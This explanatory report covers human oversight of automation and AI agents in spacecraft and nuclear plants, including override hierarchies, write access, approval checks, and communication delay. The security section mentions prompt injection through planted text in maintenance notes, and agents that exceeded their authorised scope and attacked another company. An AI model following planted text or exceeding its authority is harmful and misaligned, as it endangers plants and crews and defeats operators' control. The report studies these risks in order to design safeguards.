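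In July 2023, astronaut Frank Rubio commanded three robots from orbit. He could select a task on a screen and have a robot do all of it, or move the robot himself with a joystick and a device that let him feel the forces on its hand. *Orbiting astronaut oversees robot team* (2023) reports that he mostly pointed and clicked, and took direct control when necessary. The tasks included removing a stuck pin from a lander and having the humanoid robot Rollin' Justin set a seismometer on the ground, during which Rubio could feel the instrument's resistance. According to DLR's *Surface Avatar* (2023), he finished all the tasks in the two-hour session, most of them without help.

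Jonny Kim worked with four robots in the last session, in July 2025. ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands* describes how the robot dog Spot found sample containers on its own and carried them to a handover station. Kim then used both direct control and preset commands to have Rollin' Justin take them to the lander. In earlier sessions, robots such as ESA's Interact rover needed direct control throughout.

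Spot once failed to grasp a container, detected the failure and succeeded on a second attempt. This saved the astronaut work, but an operator busy with another robot may never learn of such a failure. A gripper that is wearing out may need more attempts for each grasp until it stops working, so the display should report retries as well as finished tasks.

The experimenters also jammed a leg of Bert, a smaller robot dog. Kim had Bert try different ways of walking and rated each one until it found a gait that worked on three legs. He then steered Bert through a cave with a joystick, using its cameras to see. Rating the gaits let him influence the robot's learning without controlling each leg by hand, which no person could do.

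DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) reports that Kim completed every task, including the optional ones, in two and a half hours. He had prepared with Neal AI, an assistant built on a language model from the French company Mistral AI, which answered his questions about the robots and their controls. DLR does not say that Neal AI commanded any of the robots.

These sessions showed that one astronaut can direct several robots and switch between levels of robot independence. The published accounts, which come from the organisations that built the system, do not compare the levels for errors, workload or situation awareness, so it is not clear which level works best. A communication delay much longer than the station's would make direct control harder.

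### What happens when the robotic arm's automation fails

The best controlled evidence on this choice comes from the robotic-arm experiment by Li, Wickens, Sarter and Sebok (2014), one of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis of degrees of automation. Thirty-six people, acting as payload specialists, moved a simulated arm from one position to another. One kind of conventional automation recommended camera views, and another helped control the arm's path.

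People could steer the arm themselves, follow a path that the automation displayed, or let the automation move the arm. This path automation failed in some runs, and in others the failure was in a separate function that was supposed to keep the arm away from hazards.

Each increase in the automation's role improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked, but when it failed, the people who had relied on it most did much worse. The experimenters concluded that a moderate role was preferable because it helped enough with routine work and avoided the worst outcomes after a failure.

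The displayed path is a good example of that middle stage. The operator can compare the path with the camera view before moving the arm along it, and stays in practice at steering. The failures of hazard avoidance are also relevant to run-time assurance, because an operator who depends on a safety filter can be unprepared when it fails. But the participants were not astronauts working with an arm they knew well, and a simulated collision has no real consequences, so the size of the effect may differ in orbit.

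### Sharing a reactor

In a nuclear plant, operators mostly share control with conventional automation through setpoints, which are target values. An operator at a pressurised water reactor might set the turbine to go from 100 to 80 per cent load at 1 per cent a minute. The controller that keeps the coolant's average temperature steady then moves the control rods further into the core to reduce its power.

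Meanwhile, the operator can adjust the amount of boron dissolved in the cooling water. Boron absorbs neutrons, which weakens the chain reaction. The operator controls the boron and the controller moves the rods, but both affect reactor power. If the operator dilutes the boron too much, the controller pushes the rods further in to compensate. Power and temperature look normal, and the mistake shows only in the rod position. Rods that are already deep in the core also have less effect when they drop in a trip, so plants limit how far in they may be and sound an alarm near that limit.

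The operator controls the water level in a steam generator in a similar way, by setting a target and letting the controller move the feedwater valve. The controller usually also compares steam flow out with water flow in, because the level alone can be misleading. When steam demand rises suddenly, bubbles in the water expand and the level rises at first, even though the generator is losing water. An operator who closed the valve in response would work against the controller and make the later fall in level worse.

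Permissives are signals that allow an action only under stated conditions. In a typical Westinghouse pressurised water reactor, a low-power trip stops the reactor if power passes about 25 per cent during start-up. Operators may block this trip once at least two of four detectors show more than about 10 per cent power, and the trip is restored automatically when power falls again. One interlock stops both the operator and the automatic controller from withdrawing the control rods above about 103 per cent power. Another stops only the controller when turbine load is below about 15 per cent, so the operator can still move them. The protection system acts independently of both interlocks if power keeps rising.

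At a hold point, the plant stays at one power level until someone completes a check and approves the next step. For example, a crew raising power might stop when the neutron detectors read 30 per cent and find that a calculation from the heat in the cooling water gives 33 (illustrative figures). If nobody corrected the detectors, an interlock set at 103 per cent would act at a true power of about 113. An agent could do the calculation and show the difference, and a licensed operator would decide whether to keep raising power.

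These arrangements are also the safest place to use an agent built on a language model. The agent could propose a new setpoint and give its reasons, conventional software could check that the value and the rate of change are within limits, and the operator could enter the setpoint. A wrong proposal would then be visible as a single number, which is much easier to check than a stream of valve movements.

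Blended commands work poorly for a reactor. Many of its commands have no useful middle value, since a pump is either on or off and a half-closed isolation valve doesn't stop the flow. Procedures depend on each step having a definite result that a second person can confirm. Most adjustments are also slow enough for the operator and the controller to take turns, so combining their commands would gain little.

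The integral term in a feedwater controller makes things worse. Suppose the steam line of one generator has broken. The operator commands its feedwater valve to close, because more water would keep cooling the reactor too fast, while the controller's output is a valve opening of 60 per cent to hold the level (again illustrative). With equal weights, the valve opens 30 per cent. The level keeps falling, so the controller's running total of errors grows until its output reaches 100 per cent, which leaves the valve half open despite the operator's command.

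## Who can override whom

In the broken steam line example, the feedwater valve stayed half open because neither the operator nor the controller could cancel the other's command. An override is a command that cancels or blocks another party's command. Reactor designers usually give final authority to the protection system, while NASA usually gives it to the crew.

### The reactor rule and the spacecraft rule

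The reactor rule comes from the engineering standard IEEE 603. Once a protective action has begun, the equipment must complete it, and only a deliberate act by an operator may then return the equipment to normal. US regulations still use the 1991 edition, but later editions have the same clause. The standard also requires controls for starting the automatic protective actions by hand, so operators can shut down a reactor whenever they see fit, though they cannot stop a shutdown partway through.

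One reason is that a protective action stopped partway can be worse than none. Suppose an emergency sequence closes the normal water supply and then starts the emergency pumps. If an operator stopped it between the two steps, the core would get no water from either source. Under the rule, the crew also doesn't need to understand an accident in its first seconds.

For spacecraft, NPR 8705.2, which sets the requirements a vehicle must meet before NASA lets it carry astronauts, requires that the crew be able to manually override high-level automation, including automatic aborts and mode changes, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. That exception could apply while a rocket is climbing through thick air, when a brief steering error can break it apart. NASA requires this override because a spacecraft often has no safe state to return to, and because astronauts may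 notice something the software's designers did not foresee.

The two rules differ mainly because mistakes have different costs. Let p be the chance that the automation is wrong. An operator who wants to do the least harm on average should override only if:

p > harm from blocking a correct action ÷ (harm from blocking a correct action + harm from allowing a wrong one)

If a needless reactor trip does 1 unit of harm and blocking a necessary trip does 1,000 (illustrative figures), the operator should be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the protection system is wrong before blocking a trip. Nobody can be that sure after reading a few gauges for a few seconds. During a spacecraft landing, a needless abort and blocking a necessary one might be equally likely to kill the crew. The crew then need only be more than 50 per cent sure that the system is wrong, and a look out of the window can be enough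 for that.

### The rules in real emergencies

In February 1983, the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey signaled the reactor to shut down, but the breakers that should have cut power to the control rods did not open. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later. The manual switch worked because it used a separate coil in each breaker. The automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier, but the operators had used the manual switch so promptly that nobody noticed.

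Starting a protective action by hand can go wrong too. At Davis-Besse in June 1985, the plant had lost its main feedwater, and an operator tried to start the auxiliary supply before the automatic system did. He pressed the wrong two buttons, which signaled low steam pressure, as if a pipe had broken, and the system shut off auxiliary water to both steam generators. Equipment faults then delayed the recovery, and the generators went without feedwater for about 12 minutes, though the core was unharmed. The operator was trying to do what the protection system was designed to do, so better labels or a step to confirm his choice would have helped more than a rule about priority.

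IEEE 603 protects a safety sequence from interruption only until it is complete. After that, the crew manages the equipment and can reverse the sequence's effects, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency cooling.

The reactor rule also assumes that the protective action is safe. When the crew at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button in 1986, graphite sections at the lower ends of the control rods pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which at first raised the power. Engineers later redesigned the rods. Letting operators interrupt the shutdown would have been a poor substitute, because the power rose within seconds.

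Soyuz TM-5 is a good argument for letting a spacecraft's crew override its automation. In September 1988, its return burn stopped early, but the automatic sequence continued towards discarding the section that held the engine, without which the two men aboard could not have left orbit. They stopped the sequence and landed a day later. Before Starliner could dock, people likewise had to reverse what its protective software had done.

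Some spacecraft emergencies leave the crew no time to decide. In October 2018 a booster struck the rocket carrying Soyuz MS-10 about two minutes after launch, and the automatic escape system pulled the capsule clear. If the system had waited for the crew's consent, it might have acted too late.

It can be hard to know which system to override, as the crew of Gemini 8 found in March 1966. Their spacecraft began to roll while docked to Agena, an uncrewed target vehicle. Neil Armstrong and David Scott suspected Agena, so they turned off its controls and undocked. The fault was in a thruster on their own craft that would not stop firing, and without Agena's weight to slow the spin, it sped up to about one turn a second. This showed that Agena was not the cause. Armstrong then shut down the main thrusters and steadied the craft with a separate set meant for re-entry.

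To decide well whether to override an automatic action, an operator needs to know what triggered it and to have evidence about the trigger from a source the automation did not use. The crew of Soyuz TM-5 knew that the burn had been too short, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island trusted a misleading water level. The operator also needs to know what state the equipment will be in if the action stops halfway, and whether the action can restart. A display beside the override button could show both. If the display cannot show them, the operator has a good reason to let the action finish.

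### A priority order for four parties

In a plant with a protection system, an operator, a conventional controller and an agent, the ranking could look like this:

| Rank | Party | What it may override | What may override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protection system and interlocks | All other commands, but only for a few specified actions | Nothing until the action is complete; then a deliberate reset by the operator |
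| 2 | Operator | The controller and the agent, at any time | The protection system and interlocks |
| 3 | Conventional controller | Requests from the agent that break its limits | The operator and everything above |
| 4 | Agent | Nothing; it may only make requests | All the others |

Many digital plants enforce such an order with a small logic device at each pump or valve that receives all the commands and passes on the one with the highest priority. After a steam line break, the protection system might command a feedwater valve to close while the operator's last setting is 50 per cent open, the controller's output is 60 and the agent is requesting 70 (illustrative figures). The valve closes fully. When the operator resets the protection signal, the valve should stay closed until someone gives it a new command. If it instead followed the remaining command with the highest priority, which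 is the operator's, the reset would reopen it to 50 per cent.

A command that makes the plant safer can deserve priority even when it comes from a low-ranking party, but it is better for the agent to recommend a reactor trip and let the operator initiate it. An agent that checks the plant every minute makes about 526,000 checks a year. If it could trip the reactor itself and did so wrongly in one check out of 100,000, it would cause about five needless trips a year. Most US reactors go a year or more without an unplanned trip.

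The operator also needs a way to cut off the agent without going through the agent's own software. After a cut-off, the agent must not send the same request by another route, such as changing the controller's target instead of adjusting the valve directly.

Andreas Bye of the Halden project describes a similar separation in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026). The control loop contains everything that directly affects the plant in real time, including the operators, while the safety loop handles emergency shutdown. Designers traditionally make the safety loop dependable by using different kinds of equipment, analogue backups and mathematical proof. Bye thinks this loop is not ready for AI, since the industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital equipment in it.

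### What US law says about the controls

Federal rule 10 CFR 50.54 (eCFR) requires a running reactor at an existing plant to have a licensed operator or senior operator at the controls at all times, in addition to the senior operator in the control room. The rule also reserves the controls for licensed people.

In the newer rule for advanced reactors, eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines "controls" narrowly, as mechanisms that directly affect a reactor's power level or reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away). The definition covers control rod drives but not ventilation fans.

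Some equipment can affect the reactor indirectly. At existing plants, people may operate it only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. A newer rule in the eCFR requires only that a licensed operator be monitoring plant conditions at the time, and it exempts plants while they automatically follow grid demand. An agent might therefore have to wait for permission under the first rule but be able to act under the second while an operator monitors the plant. Neither rule was written with language models in mind, and it is unclear how the NRC would apply them.

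Paragraphs (x) and (y) of 50.54 let existing plants depart from the licence in an emergency, just as the newer rule does, if a senior operator approves. At a plant that has permanently shut down, a certified fuel handler may approve the departure instead.

Legal permission to break a licence limit does not unlock any equipment, so an interlock can still block the operator's command. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which interlocks people can bypass, and how.

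A plant may depart from its licence only if no adequate action that the licence permits is "immediately apparent". An agent that can search the whole licence in seconds may find a permitted action that the crew would have missed, and the plant may then lose its grounds for departing. If the agent is wrong about that action, it could discourage a departure needed to protect the public. The law gives the decision to a senior operator, who must therefore judge whether the agent's alternative is adequate.

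### Part 53 and reactors that do not need an operator's help

The newer rule, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. It is an optional route for licensing new reactors and leaves existing plants under their old rules.

Part 53 sorts plants into two classes. Interaction-dependent plants need people to help limit the effects of an accident, and their operators hold individual licences, as they do today. Self-reliant plants must limit those effects without human help. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five criteria, all of which a design must meet. Three require the safety limits, the risk analysis and the division of work to hold without relying on human action. Another requires the accident analysis to show that no important human actions are needed as an extra layer of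 protection.

The remaining criterion goes further than IEEE 603. It requires safety features that credible human errors cannot disable, whether someone does the wrong thing or fails to do the right one. The features must also not need a person to operate them by hand after equipment fails. At a plant that meets this criterion, an operator who misread a water level and cut off the emergency cooling should not be able to endanger the core.

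The people at the controls of a self-reliant plant are "generally licensed reactor operators". In eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, the rule itself grants the licence to anyone employed in a position that may involve manipulating the controls, as long as they observe its restrictions. They too can approve emergency departures from the plant's licence for the sake of safety, which is odd because their actions are not supposed to matter for safety. The power makes sense as protection against mistakes in the design analysis, but it may be hard to use well in a job with little practice at handling accidents.

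The NRC has also proposed Part 57, which would let applicants include off-site or autonomous operation in their designs for microreactors and other reactors with low potential for harm. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet of reactors. An override would then depend on that person noticing which reactor needed it. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) also lists a revision of the operator licensing rules, and on 1 July the NRC (2026) proposed a wide package of changes to reactor licensing and oversight.

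### Whether an agent should have write access

An agent with read access can see plant data. With write access it can also send commands that change the equipment.

The first argument for denying write access to agents built on language models is reliability. Bye points out that engineers can show, to some extent, that a trained controller gives the same output for the same input, so they can test it much like other software. A language model, by contrast, can invent things. He writes that AI engineers may be satisfied with correct answers 94 per cent of the time, but nuclear process control needs failure rates around one in a million.

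Security is another reason. An agent that reads maintenance notes or messages may follow text that looks like an instruction. If it has write access, a planted sentence could lead it to move a valve. Agents can also go beyond their instructions without an attacker's help. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how general-purpose agents exceeded their authorised scope in July and attacked the company Hugging Face.

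Most reactors would also gain little, because the protection system already takes the fastest actions and the slower ones usually leave time for an operator to enter a number.

The argument for allowing some commands is that the harm they can do can be limited. Bye describes a machine-learning agent that controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry, where a classic controller could not be used. It worked perfectly once trained. He thinks such a controller might be acceptable in a nuclear plant if it had limited inputs and outputs that engineers could test, and if separate safety systems handled the consequences of a failure. The claim that the plant is safe would then depend on those systems, so the AI itself would not need to be safe.

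Who should have the final say also depends on the worst possible outcome. Bye suggests that a fully autonomous reactor might be acceptable in a remote place underground or on the Moon, but he expects ordinary plants to still need human oversight. On a spacecraft, the crew may be asleep, ill or on a spacewalk when the cabin needs more airflow, and waiting for them could be worse than a small mistake by the agent.

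With bounded write access to a cabin fan, for example, an agent might be allowed to request speeds from 40 to 80 per cent, in steps of no more than 10 points, up to three times an hour. Conventional software would check each request against these limits and the carbon dioxide level, and return the fan to its normal speed if the agent stopped responding. The agent could not change the limits or erase the log. Designers must also check combinations of permitted commands, because slowing one fan may be harmless but slowing all the fans in a module could let carbon dioxide collect around a sleeping astronaut.

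The argument for denying agents write access is stronger for reactor controls, protection equipment and any command that nobody can undo. For reversible commands with small effects, the limits matter more than the kind of software requesting them, and trials could reasonably start there. Keeping an agent read-only does not guarantee that it cannot affect the process. Bye warns of hidden links, such as a document search tool that starts giving live advice to experts who can change the process. If they enter whatever the tool suggests, it effectively has write access.

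### What people in spaceflight want

There is a little evidence of how much authority spacecraft crews would give such agents. Anderson (2026) sent a survey to 123 specialists for *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, a doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University. Only 25 replied, most of whom had been astronauts or had taken part in simulated missions on Earth.

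None of the 25 favoured letting AI make decisions fully autonomously. They consistently preferred an AI assistant under human supervision and considered it essential that humans could always override it. How much independence they would accept depended on the situation. They would tolerate very little risk in life support and navigation but more in scientific experiments, and they wanted reliability closer to perfect in more serious scenarios. All of them wanted to help develop and train the systems they would use.

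The sample is too small to show that nobody in the group wants full autonomy. If 12 of the 123 wanted it, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 6 per cent of the time. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not be typical. Surveys also measure what people prefer, which may differ from what would keep them safe. For example, the automation that saved the Soyuz MS-10 crew acted without waiting for them.

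### Why approval can be a weak check

Supervision often means that a person must approve each action before the agent carries it out. This can fail to give the person full control, even when they try hard.

Bye's figures show how much such a check would have to achieve. Suppose an agent is right 94 per cent of the time and its operator catches 90 per cent of the wrong proposals (the second figure is illustrative). The share of all proposals that are wrong and get through is:

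0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006

That is 6 in 1,000. If the operator missed only 1 wrong proposal in 100, which is SPAR-H's nominal error rate for diagnosis, the result would be 6 in 10,000, still 600 times the target of one in a million. To reach the target, the operator could miss only one wrong proposal in 60,000. A more accurate agent would help, but its mistakes would also be harder to notice because they would be rarer.

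People can miss a mistake even when the readings that contradict it are displayed in front of them, as many of the AutoCAMS students did. Approval also takes time. An agent that requests 240 approvals in an eight-hour shift leaves the operator two minutes for each and no time for other work. An operator who has approved the last hundred requests without trouble also has little reason to examine the next one closely.

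Approval also adds little if the operator sees only the evidence the agent chose. Bye asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" He worries that people who only review a machine's work may lose the ability to intervene, or never acquire it. He tentatively suggests the "wild idea" of having a language model deliberately mix bad advice with good to keep operators alert. Bainbridge's objection to artificial failures applies here, since operators might learn to ignore good advice in an emergency.

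It would be safer to require approval only rarely and to make the operator think before giving it. Conventional software can enforce limits on small, reversible actions, which leaves the operator with a few consequential decisions per shift. Before a steam generator is isolated, for example, the display could require the operator to read the radiation level on each steam line and identify the leaking generator before it shows the agent's answer. If the two answers differ, the valve stays as it is while a second crew member checks the instruments.

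## Working with delayed or distant human help

A spacecraft crew may be millions of kilometres from the people best able to check an agent's proposal, and may have to act before their answer arrives.

### How long an answer takes

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 299,800 kilometres a second. Dividing the distance by this speed gives the delay:

| | Distance from Earth | One way | Question and answer |
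|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, on average | 384,400 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars at its nearest | 55.8 million km | 3.1 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | 401 million km | 22.3 minutes | 44.6 minutes |

Mars passes Earth about every 26 months. It rarely comes as close as 55.8 million kilometres, and on some passes it gets no closer than about 100 million. Published figures for the longest one-way signal delay range from 20 to 24 minutes.

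Crews rehearse their response to emergencies such as fires and start it without asking anyone, while slow faults can wait for help from Earth. Wu and Vera (2019), in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, are most concerned with critical-system faults that have unpredictable consequences. The crew must start work on these immediately, without a written procedure.

Suppose that a cooling pump slows down for no known reason and the ship's computers start to warm by half a degree a minute (all numbers are illustrative). They are 30 degrees below the temperature at which they shut down, so the crew has 60 minutes. Engineers on Earth need 15 minutes to study the data, and the crew needs 20 to make the repair. The total is:

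time for help = exchanges × round trip + work on Earth + work on board

| | One exchange | Three exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Mars at its nearest | 41 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | 80 minutes | 169 minutes |

Near the Moon, the crew can wait for advice from Earth. When the crew is at Mars and the planet is farthest from Earth, even one exchange of messages takes too long. If the computers warmed ten times more slowly, the crew would have ten hours and could wait for advice at either distance.

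One exchange is often not enough, because engineers typically suggest a cause, ask the crew to test it and use the result to choose the next test. A crew near Mars can gain time by switching off half of the computers, which would extend the available time from one hour to about two. Engineers can also send instructions for several outcomes in one message, such as what to do if the flow recovers and what to do if it does not. The advice then takes 80 minutes instead of 169, which is within the two hours.

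### From steering to setting goals

Someone steering a distant rover sees where it was when its camera took the picture, and the rover keeps moving until their command arrives. The distance it travels in between is its speed multiplied by the round-trip signal time. Perseverance moves at about 4 centimetres a second, so it would cover about 16 metres with Mars at its nearest to Earth and 112 metres with Mars at its farthest.

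Delay also makes a driver overcorrect. A driver who sees the rover drifting left steers right, sees no change, and steers further right. By the time the first correction shows, the later ones are already on their way. If x is the rover's distance from its planned line, T is the round trip, and the driver steers back at a speed proportional to the last distance seen, then:

rate of change of x = −k × x(t − T)

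The rover settles on the line only if k × T is less than π/2 (about 1.57). Above that, it swings more and more widely. On the Moon, k can be as high as 0.6 per second, which allows fairly brisk steering. When Mars is farthest from Earth, the limit is about 0.035 per minute, so the driver can correct at most about 3.5 per cent of the visible error each minute.

In the 1960s William Ferrell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that people operating a remote manipulator under delay would, without instruction, make a small movement, wait to see the result, and move again. This move-and-wait control is stable but slow. A task of 20 ten-second movements takes 3 minutes 20 seconds without delay and about 4 minutes on the Moon, but 15 hours on Mars at its farthest. It also works only if nothing important changes during the wait, which rules it out for landing a spacecraft.

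Goal commands, like those astronauts gave robots in the Surface Avatar experiments, need only one exchange for a whole task, but the robot needs enough autonomy to deal with whatever it meets on the way. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, gives Curiosity and Perseverance as examples, since both rovers use cameras and onboard software to assess hazards and steer around them.

### The experts behind an astronaut

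Apollo 11 shows how much a crew can gain from experts who answer quickly. On 20 July 1969, about seven minutes before landing on the Moon, the guidance computer displayed program alarm 1202. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin did not recognise the number and asked Houston for help.

Jack Garman, a 24-year-old engineer in a back room, did recognise it. In a rehearsal two weeks earlier, controllers had needlessly aborted a landing over a similar alarm, and Garman had then handwritten a list of the alarms. The 1202 alarm meant the computer was overloaded and was dropping less important jobs. The landing could continue as long as the alarm did not keep recurring and the guidance still worked. Garman told the guidance officer, Steve Bales, and 27 seconds after Armstrong first reported the alarm, Houston cleared the crew to continue. Four more alarms followed before touchdown.

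The controllers themselves took about 24 of those seconds. With the signal delay from Mars, their answer would have arrived less than a minute before touchdown when the planet was nearest and about 38 minutes after the landing when it was farthest. An onboard agent could easily store Garman's list, but it would also need to judge, as the controllers did from telemetry, whether the guidance was still good enough for a landing.

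Crews on the International Space Station depend on the ground even more. According to *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* (Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, 2022), more than 80 experts with over 600 years of combined experience monitor the station every day. The crew usually cannot see the telemetry these experts use. Controllers carry out some procedures without the crew and guide the crew through others, sometimes reading out each step. They may also change the vehicle's settings to test a diagnosis without the crew knowing.

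Vera (*From Space to Street*, 2025) counts about 70 flight controllers in 22 disciplines across three daily shifts. More than 30 engineers also staff a separate room that investigates faults. The participants at one meeting about an anomaly had a combined 747 years of relevant experience, an average of 17 each.

When something breaks, controllers consider how soon the fault will take effect, what the next worst failure would be, whether several symptoms have a common cause, and which other signs would confirm it. They need this judgement because, as Vera puts it, response procedures are "one failure deep". For example, a procedure for a failed pump may assume that the spare works.

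### NASA's red rating

NASA uses the term "human-systems integration architecture" for the arrangement of crew, vehicle, ground experts, data and communication that keeps a mission going. A NASA board tracks about 30 risks to astronauts, including the risk that this arrangement will be inadequate far from Earth, where the crew might not be able to keep its vehicle working without help.

Buckland and colleagues use past missions to estimate how likely a crew is to need urgent help from the ground. The station has averaged 1.7 significant anomalies a year that needed urgent diagnosis by mission control, and had three or four a year in its early "burn-in" phase. On 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions, the crew relied heavily on the ground's expertise during a significant anomaly.

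Vera reports that the station had 33 vehicle incidents that required urgent diagnosis. It also had 660 class 2 alarms, which require the crew or ground to act immediately to prevent injury or damage. That is about 29 alarms a year, or one every 12 or 13 days. For Apollo, Vera reports 362 anomalies, 35 of them significant, or about three significant anomalies per mission.

At the station's average rate, a three-year trip to Mars would bring about five urgent incidents. If they occur independently, the chance of having none is:

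P(none) = e^(−1.7 × 3) ≈ 0.006

A new ship that never left its burn-in phase would have 9 to 12. Both estimates are rough, because the station is larger and more complicated than a Mars ship is likely to be, and regular deliveries of spares have helped maintain it. But the exact rate does not change the conclusion that a Mars crew will face several urgent faults.

The board rates the risk red, or high, for lunar missions longer than 30 days and for any Mars mission, because a malfunction could end the mission or kill the crew. On shorter lunar missions and in low Earth orbit, Buckland and colleagues expect ground support to control the risk well if communication is good. The rating is based on historical counts, interviews and reconstructed timelines of past station faults, which analysts extrapolated to a Mars journey. It shows how much help a crew would lose but does not measure how much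 of that help an agent could replace.

Wu and Vera warn against expecting a "mission control in a box". At a 2018 meeting of 59 specialists, they found that existing intelligent software could solve only problems similar to earlier ones, and that people supplied the critical thinking for new ones. This judgement needs to be tested again because language models can suggest causes for unfamiliar faults. The trials of Daphne-AT did not test it.

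### Remote Agent and the engine that kept running

NASA first let an AI system control a spacecraft in May 1999, when Remote Agent ran on the Deep Space 1 probe. Controllers sent Remote Agent goals instead of timed commands, and its three programs worked on the goals in turn.

A planner turned the goals into a schedule, and an executive carried it out by commanding the equipment. A diagnostic program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of how each part should behave. If the readings didn't match the model, Livingstone identified which failure would explain them and looked for a way around it. The probe's ordinary fault protection stayed ready to take over.

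The experiment began on 17 May. The next day, controllers noticed that the engine was still running after Remote Agent should have switched it off. Two parts of the executive had reached a deadlock, in which each waited for the other. This can happen when a program checks whether an event has occurred and then sleeps until it receives a signal. If the signal comes between the check and the sleep, the program misses it and waits indefinitely. The gap lasts a tiny fraction of a second, so ground tests had not revealed the error.

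Controllers stopped the experiment and found the cause of the deadlock. They judged it unlikely to recur and ran a shorter test on 21 May without changing the software. Over the two runs, Remote Agent achieved the experiment's goals and handled simulated failures of an electronics unit, a sensor and a thruster.

In 1997 Klaus Havelund and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center examined part of the executive with a program that tries every possible order of events. They found five timing errors. The deadlock that later occurred in flight was the same kind of error as one of these, but it was in code they had not examined. Mathematical analysis can therefore find some rare errors in an agent more easily than repeated trials can, though nobody can yet analyse a large language model in this way.

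The deadlock did little harm because an ion engine changes a probe's course slowly. During a landing, the same error could have destroyed the craft before anyone on Earth knew about it. An onboard agent therefore needs a separate, simpler program that detects when an expected action has not happened.

### Who checked the AI-planned Mars drives

For Perseverance's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, Claude planned the route on Earth, where engineers had time to check it. Mars was nearly on the far side of the Sun, so a signal took about 20 minutes to reach the rover.

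Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran the planned commands through a digital twin, a computer replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything. The rover's human drivers also reviewed the route using pictures from the rover's own cameras, while Claude had worked from orbital images. The ground-level pictures showed sand ripples on both sides of one narrow passage more clearly, so the drivers adjusted the path there. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, with its onboard software still able to avoid hazards.

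The two checks find different errors. A digital twin can show that the rover will accept the commands and will not tilt too far on the mapped slope, but it will miss a patch of soft sand that isn't on the map. The drivers could correct the plan because they had evidence that the model lacked. Two successful drives are too few to show how often the model misreads terrain. The rover was also standing still while people worked, but a crew with a failing pump will not be able to wait like that.

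### Old information and new commands

On a Mars mission, the crew, the ground and the agent will often be working from information of different ages. Take the failing pump again, with a one-way delay of 22 minutes (the times are illustrative):

| Ship's time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | Pump A slows; the agent sends the readings to Earth |
| 14:15 | The crew finds that spare pump B leaks, shuts it off and repairs pump A |
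| 14:22 | Earth receives the readings from 14:00 |
| 14:37 | Earth receives news of the leak; engineers have just sent a command to switch to pump B |
| 14:59 | The command reaches the ship |

The command was sensible when the engineers sent it, but an agent that obeyed it because it was the latest to arrive would send coolant through the leaking pump. Engineers can prevent this by including with each command the time of their latest data and the conditions under which the command still applies, such as "only if pump B has not been shut off since 14:00". If a condition is no longer true, the agent should hold the command and show it to the crew.

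Buckland and colleagues expect that even the short delay to the Moon may lead controllers to avoid "commanding in the blind", or sending a command without knowing the vehicle's present state.

The crew should have authority over urgent faults because it has the newest information and bears the consequences. Vera proposes that onboard systems automate as much as is safe, that the crew act as "sensors" and flexible problem solvers, and that ground controllers manage everything that is not urgent. The crew also needs a way to inhibit automation while working on a system. Ground controllers would have to stop changing settings without the crew's knowledge, at least on equipment the crew might be repairing.

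A crew with the newest information can still make a poor decision if it is tired, committed to a wrong diagnosis, or affected by the fault it is trying to fix, such as bad air. The crew should therefore ask Earth for a second opinion before taking an irreversible step that can wait. Crew and ground can agree before the mission which steps need a second opinion and how long the crew must wait for it. The agent may advise both, but if their instructions conflict, it should show the conflict to the crew instead of quietly choosing which to follow.

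The ground can give a useful second opinion only if it knows what has already happened. Wu and Vera found that existing tools gave little support for documenting how a crew resolved a fault. A log should record:

- each reading, with its sensor and the time of measurement
- what the crew saw, heard or smelled
- every command, who or what gave it, and whether the equipment obeyed
- the causes that the crew and agent considered, and why they rejected some
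- temporary repairs, muted alarms and changed limits that are still in force

Conventional software should record the readings and commands, as with a handover message. The agent can then send the ship's current state first, then the changes and the detailed data. Engineers who start with the current state are less likely to work on a problem the crew has already solved.

### Purdue's remote reactor test

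Remote operators of a reactor on Earth have almost no signal delay, but they face some of the same problems. Purdue University researchers see a financial reason to try remote operation, since staff in one control room could monitor several reactors hundreds or thousands of miles away.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced a first test on 13 July 2026. Patel's September article appears to describe the same test. Researchers in Idaho Falls adjusted the power of PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue in Indiana. Supercomputers in Idaho calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod, and the instructions travelled through a data platform and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. Light in optical fibre covers that route in about 20 milliseconds, but computing and network equipment add to the delay.

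The researchers first used a conventional automatic control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) in a simulation of the reactor's physics. The system smoothed out small fluctuations and held the power steady. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout and could have overruled any instruction.

The announcement says only that nobody on site moved a control rod by hand during the adjustments. It does not name anyone who stood by at the reactor. US rules require a licensed operator at the controls of a running reactor, so a qualified person was presumably present.

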